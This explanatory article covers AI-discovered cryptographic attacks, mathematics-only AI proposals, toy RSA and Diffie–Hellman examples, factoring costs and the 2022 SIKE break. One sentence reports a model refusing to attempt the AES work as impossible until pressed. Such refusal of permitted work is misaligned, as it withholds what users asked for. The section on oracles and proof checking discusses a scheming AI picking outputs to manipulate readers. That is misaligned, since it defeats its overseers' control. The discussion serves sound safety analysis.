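# Dual-Use Mathematics from AI: Cryptanalysis, Faster Algorithms and Weapons Design

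## How can a correct theorem be dangerous?

Dual-use mathematics serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. The standard example is cryptography. Banks, browsers and governments protect data with schemes that are safe only because certain computations are difficult. A mathematician who finds a fast way to do one of those computations advances number theory but also gains a way to read other people's messages. Faster methods of optimization and simulation raise a similar concern, as do some of the calculations behind weapons design. The subject matters more now that AI systems produce original mathematics, including attacks on cryptographic schemes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced such attacks in July and November 2026. The company says none of them works against a system in use, and NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026)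 reports that three independent researchers who had reviewed the November result called it completely impractical.

Much of the writing on AI safety concerns systems that might pursue aims of their own. One response has been to propose mathematics-only AI, which developers would train and use only to produce mathematical statements, proofs and algorithms. Such a system has no other channel to the world, so it cannot send an email, move money or break into a server. The closest published design is STEM AI, a broader proposal from 2020 for a model trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would inspect the model's internal workings to confirm that it was not reasoning about anything beyond those problems.

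Part of the attraction of STEM AI is that a system with no detailed model of people should find it much harder to trick them. The proposal builds on *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant that gives reasons for caution about AI designs that contain models of human values or behaviour. The proposal also acknowledges gaps. A model restricted to scientific problems might still create other models without that restriction, and the resulting technology might make advanced AI easier to build without making it more likely to be safe.

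Proofs are also attractive because people can check them without trusting whoever wrote them. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, bases a programme of AI control on this property, since even a very powerful system cannot fake safety by proving a false theorem. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* applies the idea to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and would release only provably correct answers to formally specified questions, so that the question fixes the content of the answer in advance. But a theorem can have many proofs, and a system with bad intentions might choose among them for their effect on the reader. The essay therefore considers a stricter version in which a program checks the proof, outputs a single bit indicating whether it received a correct one, and discards the proof.

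*Relevant limited AI* describes much the same device and grants that it may be containable, but doubts its usefulness because nobody has yet stated a plan that could save the world using only a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable. That may well be right, but reading a bank's encrypted traffic is a much smaller goal, and the same ability might be enough for it.

### True information that does harm

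The usual term for this problem is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He deliberately excluded false information, so a flawed proof that misleads an engineer doesn't count, though a correct factoring method may.

Bostrom's distinction between data hazards and idea hazards also applies to mathematics. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea whose details a prepared developer can work out alone. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, and he adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try to repeat it. A complete attack on a cipher would be a data hazard,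 and announcing that the attack exists would be an idea hazard even if every detail were withheld.

Bostrom also defined an enemy hazard, in which an adversary grows stronger by obtaining information. Whether this is harmful depends on whose side one is on. Police who learn a criminal's whereabouts are a hazard to the criminal but a benefit to most other people. The same applies to an intelligence service that can read a hostile army's messages, so calling a result "dual-use" describes both the result and the people who might hold it. Even a fully published attack can do good. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only such attempts give anyone reason to trust it. Bostrom did not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, and his typology cannot be used to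 determine how dangerous a particular theorem is.

### The argument in premises

The case for worrying about a mathematics-only AI runs as follows.

1. Some correct mathematical results enable whoever holds them to do serious harm.
2. A sufficiently capable system that outputs only mathematics can produce such results.
3. The holder needs little else in order to use them.
4. Therefore harmless aims in the system, or the absence of any aims, do not remove the danger.

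It is easiest to accept that a mathematical result can be harmful in cryptography, where a fast method of breaking a scheme is by definition a piece of mathematics. It is less clear how much harm such results allow, and there is real doubt that any single theorem could give its holder a decisive advantage. No AI system, however capable, can find a fast algorithm that does not exist, and for most of the problems that matter, nobody knows whether one does.

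The weakest point in the argument is the claim that someone with the theorem needs little else. A code-breaker with a good enough method needs a computer, a competent programmer and some intercepted traffic, but someone with an improved calculation for a nuclear weapon still needs fissile material, factories and engineers. So the argument is strongest in cryptanalysis, the study of how to defeat a cryptographic scheme without being given its secret key, and weakens as the physical requirements grow.

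Designers propose mathematics-only systems to make powerful AI safe, but their precautions constrain only the system, so a person who reads the output can still misuse a correct theorem. Even if this is ordinary misuse and the theorem is not to blame, the precautions don't prevent it.

A dual-use result can be honest, correct and exactly what the user asked for, and a person makes the harmful choice afterwards. A system that pursues its own goals instead does harm through its own choices, for instance by picking answers for their effect on readers. A narrow output channel, proof checking and ignorance of human psychology all help against such a system. With a dual-use result, proof checking can make matters worse, because the holder of a verified attack can rely on it. A single system might pose both dangers, but evidence that it has no hidden aims doesn't show that its theorems are harmless.

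### A toy RSA key

In public-key cryptography, which covers encryption and signatures, a user publishes one key and keeps a mathematically related key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it, so two parties who have never met can communicate privately. RSA is one of the older public-key schemes. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) describes how faster schemes built on elliptic curves succeeded it in securing web connections, though RSA is still widely used across the Internet.

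A small RSA key can be worked out by hand from two primes, p = 61 and q = 53. Their product is n = 3233. The owner computes (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60 × 52 = 3120 and picks a public exponent, e = 17, that shares no prime factor with 3120. The secret exponent is d = 2753, because e × d must leave remainder 1 when divided by 3120, and 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. The owner publishes 3233 and 17 and keeps everything else private.

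To send the number 65, a stranger raises it to the 17th power, divides the result by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 2790. The owner raises 2790 to the power 2753, divides by 3233 again and gets back the remainder, 65. A theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century explains why this works.

An eavesdropper sees 3233, 17 and 2790. What the eavesdropper lacks is 3120, and that number follows at once from the two primes. Dividing 3233 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes succeeds at the sixteenth attempt, with 53, and gives 3233 = 53 × 61. Hence 52 × 60 = 3120. The secret exponent now takes three lines of Euclid's algorithm, the ancient method for finding common divisors:

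3120 = 183 × 17 + 9
17 = 1 × 9 + 8
9 = 1 × 8 + 1

Working back up from the last line gives 1 = 2 × 3120 − 367 × 17. So −367 works as d, and adding 3120 gives the positive value 2753. Because the public key determines the secret key, the eavesdropper has obtained it without stealing anything.

Only size protects a real key. In practice, n commonly has 2048 binary digits (about 617 decimal digits), so finding a divisor by this method would mean searching a range of up to about 2^1024 numbers. RSA's security rests on the unproved claim that no feasible computation can factor numbers of this size. When a scheme's security depends on an unproved claim that a problem is infeasible to solve, the claim is called a hardness assumption. A usable factoring method would refute this one and let anyone who had it compute the secret half of any RSA key of that size from the public half.

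The same toy key, 3233, shows how little output an attacker needs. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* extends its one-bit oracle from theorems to every problem in the class NP, which consists of yes-or-no questions where a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" from a suitable certificate. "Does 3233 have a divisor between 2 and 29?" is such a question, and a divisor is the certificate. Any composite number has a divisor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 57, so an attacker only needs to search up to 56. The oracle answers no for 2 to 29, no for 30 to 43, no for 44 to 50, yes for 51 to 53, and no for 51 to 52, so five bits are enough to identify the factor 53. For a 2048-bit key, the same halving takes roughly 1,024 questions. All this assumes a system that can factor large numbers, and nobody has shown that one can exist on ordinary computers. If one did, it could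 reveal a secret key even through an output channel too narrow for manipulation.

### How running time grows

Whether a method is feasible depends heavily on how its running time grows with the size of the input, k. For a number n, k could be the number of binary digits, which is 12 for 3233. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its step count stays below some fixed power of k, such as k^3. Exponential time means growth like 2^k, where each extra digit multiplies the work by a constant. Trial division takes exponential time because the range it must search doubles with every two binary digits added to n.

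Two classes lie between these: quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent is a power of the logarithm of k, and subexponential time, where the exponent grows more slowly than k but faster than any power of its logarithm. (Some authors use "subexponential" more broadly.) The table shows step counts for one simple formula from each class.

| Running time | Formula | k = 64 | k = 1,024 | k = 65,536 | k = 1,048,576 |
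|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | k^3 | 2^18 | 2^30 | 2^48 | 2^60 |
| Quasi-polynomial | 2^((log₂ k)^2) | 2^36 | 2^100 | 2^256 | 2^400 |
| Subexponential | 2^(√k) | 2^8 | 2^32 | 2^256 | 2^1,024 |
| Exponential | 2^k | 2^64 | 2^1,024 | 2^65,536 | 2^1,048,576 |

A machine that performs a billion steps a second takes about one second to perform 2^30 steps, 37 years to perform 2^60, and 40 trillion years to perform 2^100. A thousand such machines working together would perform 2^60 steps in about two weeks.

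In the middle rows, quasi-polynomial growth is slower than subexponential growth in the long run, but at k = 1,024 the quasi-polynomial formula gives 2^100 steps and the subexponential one only 2^32. The two formulas are equal at k = 65,536. A theorem that moves a problem into a slower-growing class can therefore be a major advance in mathematics but useless to an attacker at the key sizes people use.

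An algorithm with a good running time can also fall short because it needs too many samples. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026) gives a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for a variant of learning with errors, a problem that underlies much of the newer cryptography. The algorithm does not threaten the original problem, because it needs more samples than the known translation between the two can supply.

### Theorem, algorithm, program

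"A way to break the cipher" can mean a theorem that an attack exists, perhaps only under a condition that nobody has yet met. It can also mean an explicit algorithm with every step written out, or a working program that takes a public key and returns the secret one.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how HAWK, a candidate scheme for digital signatures, passed through all of these stages. Earlier work had proved that an efficient way to find a certain hidden symmetry would allow an attack on schemes of this type, but left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one and turned it into an explicit attack. The company released demonstration code that runs the attack, though HAWK's larger keys remain out of practical reach. The model's attack on a weakened version of the cipher AES did not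 get past the algorithm stage, because it requires encryptions of 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, more than anyone will ever collect.

The difference matters for trust as well as use. An attack that runs can be tested by picking a random key and checking whether the program recovers it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES method was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) also describes the two results as very different in quality.

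A mathematics-only AI can deliver at most an explicit algorithm, which someone else has to turn into a program. A student could do this in an afternoon for an algorithm as short as the one that recovers 2753 from 61 and 53, and AI systems that write code make longer algorithms easier to implement too. The need to write a program therefore offers little protection when the algorithm is fast, and when it is slow, the protection comes from its running time.

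### The evidence comes from general models

No mathematics-only AI produced the recent attacks. Anthropic had earlier presented Mythos Preview as a system that finds and exploits flaws in ordinary software, which makes it very different from a sealed theorem-prover. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports on CryptanalysisBench, a set of test problems for AI code-breaking, and the model Anthropic tested on it was again Mythos Preview. The other mathematical successes Anthropic lists, including its claim that Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, also came from general models. Anthropic credited the November results to unreleased Claude models. Its statement, reproduced in full in Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului*, does not say how the company trained them or what tools they had.

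Once somebody has written a result down, other people can carry it out, whatever produced it. The November release consisted of four papers and, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, a formalization of their main claims in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A mathematics-only AI would be allowed to release both papers and formal proofs, so restricting output to mathematics would not have prevented the release even if the algorithm had been fast at real key sizes.

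It is less clear whether a mathematics-only system would have found the attacks. In the HAWK work, several copies of the model ran experiments in Python and Sage, a computer algebra program, and searched the published literature at length before the key idea appeared. A human operator advised on how to keep track of ideas. In the AES work, the model declined to try, on the grounds that improvement was impossible, until a researcher pressed it to continue.

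A confined system could still have some of this help. Developers could train a mathematics-only system on the published literature and give it a sealed calculator, whose results never leave the system, without breaching the definition. The attacks of 2026 provide little evidence of what a system with neither could find.

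## Which mathematical results would break encryption?

Cryptographic schemes rely on different mathematical problems being hard to solve, so the schemes a new theorem threatens depend on which problem it solves. A fast factoring method, for example, would break RSA but leave much other cryptography unaffected.

### Which problem protects what

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, and Diffie–Hellman key exchange relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. Diffie–Hellman lets two strangers agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. In a toy version, everyone knows the prime 29 and the number 2. Alice picks a secret exponent, 5, and announces the remainder when 2^5 is divided by 29, which is 3. Bob picks 12 and announces 7. Alice then raises 7 to the 5th power, Bob raises 3 to the 12th, and both divide by 29 to get the remainder 16, their shared secret. The eavesdropper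 knows 29, 2, 3 and 7 but needs one of the exponents, and recovering an exponent from its remainder is the discrete logarithm problem. This example has only 28 exponents to try, but real systems commonly use primes of 2048 bits or more.

Elliptic-curve schemes work in much the same way, but use points on a curve instead of remainders. The best shortcuts for the original problem do not seem to work on well-chosen curves. The fastest known general attack on these curves needs about 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer for a 256-bit key, so keys can be short. A key exchange with X25519, a modern elliptic-curve scheme, takes 64 bytes of communication, according to Patton and Schwabe.

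The newest problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These problems underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024. Both are forms of post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist attack by quantum computers. ML-KEM helps establish shared keys and ML-DSA handles digital signatures, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains.

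An attacker on either standard faces a version of a problem called learning with errors. The attacker sees many linear equations whose unknowns are secret whole numbers, and each equation is off by a small random amount. School algebra would recover the secret numbers if the equations were exact, but with these errors, each step combines the errors from several equations, and the total error soon becomes large enough to hide the answer.

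ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry. The coefficients of the equations come in 256-by-256 blocks, each determined by a list of 256 numbers, so keys can be much smaller. Stronger versions of the standards use more blocks of the same size, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). Even with this saving, a key exchange with the middle version, ML-KEM-768, takes 2,272 bytes, according to Patton and Schwabe. Without the symmetry, unstructured lattices are slower to use but give an attacker less to exploit.

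Unlike public-key schemes, AES is a symmetric cipher, in which both parties already hold the same secret key. A public-key scheme needs a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, plus a trapdoor that lets the key's owner reverse it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out that people have found only a handful of mathematical objects with these properties. A symmetric cipher needs no trapdoor, so its designer can scramble the data as messily as speed allows. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who calls symmetric cryptography "so much nonlinear muddle" and considers public-key schemes more exposed to better mathematics.

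Quantum computers do little to change this. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about 2^64 steps to find a 128-bit key, but the steps must run one after another, and splitting the search among many machines saves little. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, calls it a misconception that Grover's algorithm forces everyone to use 256-bit keys.

Hash functions, which reduce any file to a short fingerprint, are similarly messy. The signature standard SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, and Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* notes that Anthropic's lattice attack of November 2026 does not affect SLH-DSA.

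A strong symmetric cipher cannot protect traffic by itself. A browser first uses a public-key scheme to agree with a website on a fresh symmetric key, then encrypts everything else with a cipher such as AES. An eavesdropper who breaks the public-key scheme obtains that key and can read the traffic without attacking AES.

| Problem solved | Schemes lost | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring | RSA | Reads messages whose keys RSA protects; forges signatures on software updates |
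| Discrete logarithms modulo a prime | Finite-field Diffie–Hellman, ElGamal | Reads traffic, including old recordings |
| Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | X25519, ECDSA | Reads web traffic that relies on X25519 alone; impersonates websites; steals cryptocurrency |
| Module-lattice problems | ML-KEM, ML-DSA | Reads traffic that relies on ML-KEM alone; forges ML-DSA signatures |
| Recovering an AES key | AES | Reads bulk traffic and encrypted disks directly |
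| Finding inputs that match a given hash | SLH-DSA and most other signature schemes | Swaps a malicious file for a signed one |

A method of decrypting traffic exposes past messages as well as future ones, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a break is available. This practice is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". By contrast, forging signatures works only while some software still accepts the broken signature scheme.

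Owners of cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ethereum spend their money by signing with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, so anyone who can compute the secret key from the public one can take the money. An address reveals only a hash of the public key until the owner first signs a payment from it, which exposes the key itself. For this reason, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, recommended in October 2026 that owners move funds to fresh addresses, according to The Block's *'Don't rush anything'* (2026). He warned that in the worst case ECDSA could be broken within months, but nobody has announced such an attack.

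The November lattice results concerned a different problem. Researchers told CoinDesk that the work does not threaten Bitcoin, Ethereum or RSA, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

### No proof that any of this is hard

Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Russell Impagliazzo wrote that there is "no theoretical reason" why factoring or discrete logarithms should be intractable. People believed they were because attempts to solve them efficiently had failed for more than twenty years, but he noted that number-theoretic algorithms had improved greatly over the same period.

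A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor integers would also settle the most famous open question in computer science, by showing that P and NP are different classes. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers are quick to check, and it includes questions about divisors.

A successful attack is easy to confirm. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 and get 3233, and a computer can do the same with the factors of a 617-digit number almost instantly. Someone who found a factoring method could prove that it works, without revealing how, by factoring a number that a sceptic chose. A computer can also check a claimed discrete logarithm by raising the base to that exponent, and a claimed solution to a learning-with-errors problem by substituting the secret and seeing whether all the errors are small.

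An algorithm that nobody can run can't be tested this way. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* repeats remarks by Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, who made this point about quantum attacks, which are designed for machines that don't exist yet. In 2024 Yilei Chen published a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors. Experts had to check it by reading the paper, and *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* reports that Chen soon announced a bug he did not know how to fix.

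A similar claim is still unconfirmed. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose earlier work produced one of quantum computing's basic algorithms, posted a draft that claims a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Earlier research connects this problem to lattices. PostQuantum (2026) warns that the draft has not been peer reviewed, only sketches several essential proofs, and contains no attack on ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

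### What factoring costs today

The fastest known way for an ordinary computer to factor a large RSA number is the number field sieve, which grew out of an idea that John Pollard introduced in 1988. It looks for two squares that leave the same remainder on division by n, so that their difference is a multiple of n. For the toy key, 57² = 3249 leaves 16 on division by 3233, and 16 is 4². The difference 57² − 4² is 3233 itself, which factors into (57 − 4) × (57 + 4), or 53 × 61.

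With a real key, nobody could find such a pair by luck. The sieve instead collects a huge number of smaller relations between numbers that have only small prime factors. It then uses linear algebra to choose a combination of these relations in which every prime appears an even number of times, which makes both sides squares.

The usual estimate of the running time is

L_n[1/3, 1.923] = exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)),

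where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The growth is subexponential. The quadratic sieve, an earlier rival, has 1/2 in place of 1/3, as *Number Field Sieve with Provable Complexity* (2020) notes, and that change in the exponent makes an enormous difference for large numbers.

For a 1024-bit key, ln n is about 709.8. Its cube root is 8.92, and (ln ln n)^(2/3) is 3.506. Multiplying these by 1.923 gives 60.1, and e^60.1 is about 2^87 steps. For 2048 bits, the same calculation is 1.923 × 11.24 × 3.749 = 81.0, which gives about 2^117. A million machines that each performed a billion steps a second would need roughly 5,000 years for the smaller key and 5 trillion years for the larger one. Trial division would take far longer, so mathematicians have already removed most of the work a naive attacker would face.

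These estimates ignore lower-order terms. They also rest on an unproven assumption that the numbers in the sieve factor into small primes as often as random numbers of the same size do. *Number Field Sieve with Provable Complexity* describes a proof that a randomised variant finds matching squares in the expected time, but the usual analysis still relies on the assumption.

Estimates of the number field sieve's running time usually set a correction to zero because it vanishes as the number being factored grows. *Refined Analysis of the Asymptotic Complexity of the Number Field Sieve* (Le Gluher, Spaenlehauer and Thomé, 2020) proves that it vanishes very slowly. For a 2048-bit number, the usual estimate is 2^117. The leading term of the correction would raise this to 2^159, and the next term would bring it back below 2^117. The paper's experiments suggest that the series begins to settle only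 for numbers with more than about 31 billion digits. The figure of 2^117 is therefore a convention for comparing key sizes, and measurements from real factoring runs, which have reached numbers of about 800 bits, are better evidence.

### What a polynomial-time method would change

Suppose someone found an algorithm that factors a k-bit number in k^3 steps. Breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 2^33 steps, or about nine seconds on a single machine that performs a billion steps a second. Doubling the length of the key would only raise this to about 70 seconds. The time the key's owner needs for calculations also grows at roughly k^3 with ordinary methods of multiplication, so longer keys would slow the owner down as much as the attacker and could not make RSA secure again.

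A polynomial running time does not guarantee a practical break. An algorithm that takes k^11 steps would need 2^121 for a 2048-bit key, which is more than the sieve's 2^117. At 4096 bits it would be faster than the sieve, with 2^132 steps against about 2^156, but nobody could carry out either computation. Constant factors can matter just as much. If each step of the k^3 algorithm took 2^60 elementary operations, breaking a 2048-bit key would take 2^93 operations, and the key would stay safe for now. The discovery would still alarm cryptographers, because later work often improves exponents and constants.

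Knodel (2026) extends the point to all of NP in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, arguing that even a proof that P = NP would matter to cryptography only as far as the resulting algorithms were efficient. An algorithm can still weaken encryption even if it is much slower than polynomial time. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, observes in CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years* that RSA keys have to be nearly 400 bytes long, rather than the 64 one might have hoped for. Better factoring methods made these longer keys necessary, which made RSA less efficient but did not break it.

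### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor proved that factoring takes only polynomial time on a quantum computer. His method depends on finding a hidden period, as *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) explains.

For the toy key, dividing 3, 3², 3³ and so on by 3233 gives remainders that repeat with a period of 260. Halfway through the cycle, 3^130 leaves the remainder 794. The numbers on either side are 793, which shares the factor 61 with 3233, and 795, which shares the factor 53. Some starting numbers do not yield the factors this way (2, with a period of 780, is one), but trying another usually works.

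Euclid's algorithm finds the shared factors quickly on any computer. Finding the period is the hard part, because for a real key it can be nearly as large as n. A quantum computer can prepare a state that covers a vast range of exponents at once and use interference to extract the period.

The same technique solves discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves. If anyone built a large enough quantum computer, it would therefore break the schemes in three rows of the table. Shor's proof shows that factoring is not hard for every kind of machine, but it leaves open whether an ordinary computer could factor as efficiently. Further mathematics can also reduce the size of the quantum computer required. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a November 2026 paper in which AI-assisted optimization made the theoretical quantum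 attack on 2048-bit RSA more efficient.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo's 1995 paper describes five worlds that are consistent with what mathematicians can prove. He illustrates them with the story of Professor Grouse, who taught the young Gauss and asked him to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Grouse wants to humiliate Gauss with a problem that Grouse can solve but Gauss cannot.

In Algorithmica, P equals NP or something nearly as strong is true, so any problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) explains why cryptography would fail there. If a computer can quickly calculate y from x, it can quickly check a guess at x, and in this world it can then find x from y.

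Heuristica has hard problems, but they are rare, and finding one takes about as much effort as solving it. Grouse might spend a week looking for a problem that Gauss could solve in a day. In Pessiland, hard problems are common, but nobody can produce one together with its answer, so Grouse can stump Gauss only with problems he cannot solve himself.

Minicrypt has one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Grouse can pick an input x, compute the output y and ask Gauss to find an input that produces y. One-way functions are enough for symmetric encryption and digital signatures, but in Minicrypt two strangers cannot agree on a secret by talking in public. In Cryptomania they can, so Grouse and a favourite pupil can talk aloud in front of Gauss and settle on a problem that only he will be unable to solve.

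P differs from NP in the last four of these worlds, but two of them, Heuristica and Pessiland, have no useful cryptography. P ≠ NP means only that some instances of some problems are hard. Encryption needs problems that are hard almost every time someone generates a key, and whose answers the user knows. Even if such problems exist, the particular ones behind RSA or ML-KEM could be easy. Most researchers doubt that factoring is among the hardest problems in NP, so a fast factoring algorithm could exist even if P and NP differ.

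Most cryptographers expect that our world is either Minicrypt or Cryptomania. Buterin says that public-key encryption cannot be built from hash functions alone, which is roughly what separates the two. The classic theorem, by Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich, is narrower and covers only constructions that don't depend on the hash function's inner workings.

Impagliazzo also assumed that if an algorithm exists, everyone in that world knows it. In practice, if an AI system discovers a fast algorithm, its operators may be the only people who know it at first.

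### Could AI end public-key encryption?

AI Frontiers argues that AI might go beyond breaking particular schemes and show that every public-key scheme is breakable, which would mean that the real world is Minicrypt. It notes that public-key schemes come from a few tidy structures, several of which have failed, and suggests that any structure tidy enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also let an eavesdropper find it.

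Attacks are also easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. Developers can start a model on weakened ciphers and gradually strengthen them. Human scrutiny of cryptography has been relatively limited. The field's main research archive received about 2,300 papers in 2025, and AI Frontiers guesses that only a few hundred people work on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography.

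These are good reasons to expect more broken schemes, but they lend much less support to the claim about all schemes. Training can reward a model for recovering a key, but no such test exists for a theorem about every possible key exchange, including those nobody has invented. A proof checker could confirm a finished proof, though *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* cautions that experts would still need to check that the formal statement means what it should. Impagliazzo wrote that establishing Minicrypt would require proving that some one-way function is hard to reverse and also showing how to break any secret-key agreement. He added that it was unclear how anyone could even start on the second task.

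Breaking every scheme in actual use would be enough for an attacker. Past attacks give some cause for worry. In 2022, an attack that took an hour on an ordinary PC broke SIKE, a post-quantum candidate from a different branch of mathematics. AI Frontiers also reports an August 2026 attack on McEliece, a scheme built on error-correcting codes. The researchers behind the attack acknowledged help from AI, and their preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below NIST's security thresholds. That is still a long way from a practical break, which would have to work on a deployed scheme at its real key size with resources someone could obtain.

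Public-key cryptography also has more alternatives than it used to. Impagliazzo wrote in 1995 that if factoring and discrete logarithms became easy, no candidate for public-key cryptography would remain, though he omitted McEliece, which dates from 1978. Today, systems based on lattices and codes would remain. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November papers lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices but raised it in unstructured ones.

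This variety helps more if the schemes fail independently. If three families each had a one-in-five chance of being broken in some period, and those chances were independent, the chance of all three being broken would be less than 1%. But Shor's algorithm solves both factoring and discrete logarithms, and a much faster general search method could weaken many schemes together. OpenAI claims a result of this broad kind, a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a conjecture about how slow one such search must be. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported in October 2026 that nobody independent had validated it. Buterin thinks AI could plausibly improve attacks on lattices as much as the number field sieve improved on naive factoring. That is a forecast, and RSA remained usable with longer keys after the number field sieve.

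AI Frontiers makes a more modest and more convincing argument. NIST estimates that the world takes 10 to 20 years to adopt a new algorithm. If AI systems broke schemes faster than the world could replace them, people could lose the use of public-key encryption even in Cryptomania, without anyone proving a general theorem.

People in Minicrypt would have less privacy than today, but some cryptography would still work. Software updates and cryptocurrencies could continue with hash-based signatures. Users of messaging apps such as Signal would have to exchange keys in person, perhaps by scanning a code on each other's phones. For the web, the AI Frontiers commentary describes a trusted intermediary that would give each user a first key on something like a SIM card, then send a key to both the browser and the website. The intermediary could read everything, and a government could order it to.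 The commentary therefore proposes splitting the job among, for example, five providers in different countries, so that three of them would have to cooperate to reconstruct a key.

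## How have mathematicians broken ciphers before?

Mathematicians broke several public-key schemes from the 1970s onward, long before AI systems took part. One attack relied on a theorem published 25 years earlier, while others came within months of the mathematics they used. Researchers have also announced attacks that did not work, some of which caused serious alarm before anyone found the mistake.

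### SIKE and a theorem from 1997

SIKE was a post-quantum method for agreeing on a key. It relied on isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another that preserve how points add together. Every isogeny has a degree, a whole number that measures its size. SIKE was based on SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. In SIDH, Alice starts from a public curve, applies a secret isogeny and publishes the resulting curve. Bob does the same. Nobody knows a fast way to find the secret isogeny from the two curves alone.

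To reach a shared secret, however, Alice and Bob must each continue from the other's curve, which they can't do with the curve alone. They therefore also publish where their secret maps send certain agreed points, and this extra information made SIKE vulnerable.

Ernst Kani, a mathematician at Queen's University in Canada, proved the theorem behind the attack. In 1997 he studied the two-dimensional object formed by "gluing" two elliptic curves, which means identifying chosen points on one with points on the other. This object usually belongs to a single, more complicated curve, and Kani worked out exactly when it splits into two elliptic curves instead. He later said that his problem "had nothing to do with cryptography" and that the attack surprised him, according to Interesting Engineering.

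On 30 July 2022, Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, turned Kani's exceptional case into a test for guesses about a secret isogeny. An attacker guesses the first small piece of Bob's secret isogeny and uses his published points to glue two curves together. The result splits if the guess is right and almost certainly doesn't if it is wrong. The attacker can therefore confirm each piece before guessing the next, instead of guessing the whole secret at once.

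The gluing also needs a companion map, chosen so that its degree and the secret map's degree add up to a power of two. Suppose the secret map has degree 3 and the target is 16, so the companion must have degree 13. SIKE's starting curve has a known map to itself of degree 4. An attacker can use it to build maps of degree u² + 4v² for any whole numbers u and v. Since 13 = 3² + 4 × 1², a companion exists. Within weeks, Damien Robert showed that the attack did not need this special starting curve.

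Two days after the paper appeared, Sutherland (2022) reported running times for the published code in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*. On a single processor core, the code took under five minutes to solve a reduced-size challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. It broke the smallest full version of SIKE in under an hour and the three larger ones in about 2, 8 and 20 hours. Castryck and Decru later cut the time for the smallest version to about ten minutes. By 8 August, Pope (2022) had described a second implementation, written for free software, in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*.

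Earlier attacks had given some warning. In a conference talk on the attack, Castryck and Decru (2023) listed previous ones on versions with unbalanced parameters and on users who reused a key. But the best attack until then on SIDH as its designers intended it took about p^(1/4) steps, where p is the prime on which the scheme is based. For the smallest version of SIKE, p has 434 binary digits, so the attack would take about 2^108 steps. NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition only 25 days before the break. SIKE was not yet a standard, and when Google and Cloudflare tried it on some web connections in 2019, they combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve exchange.

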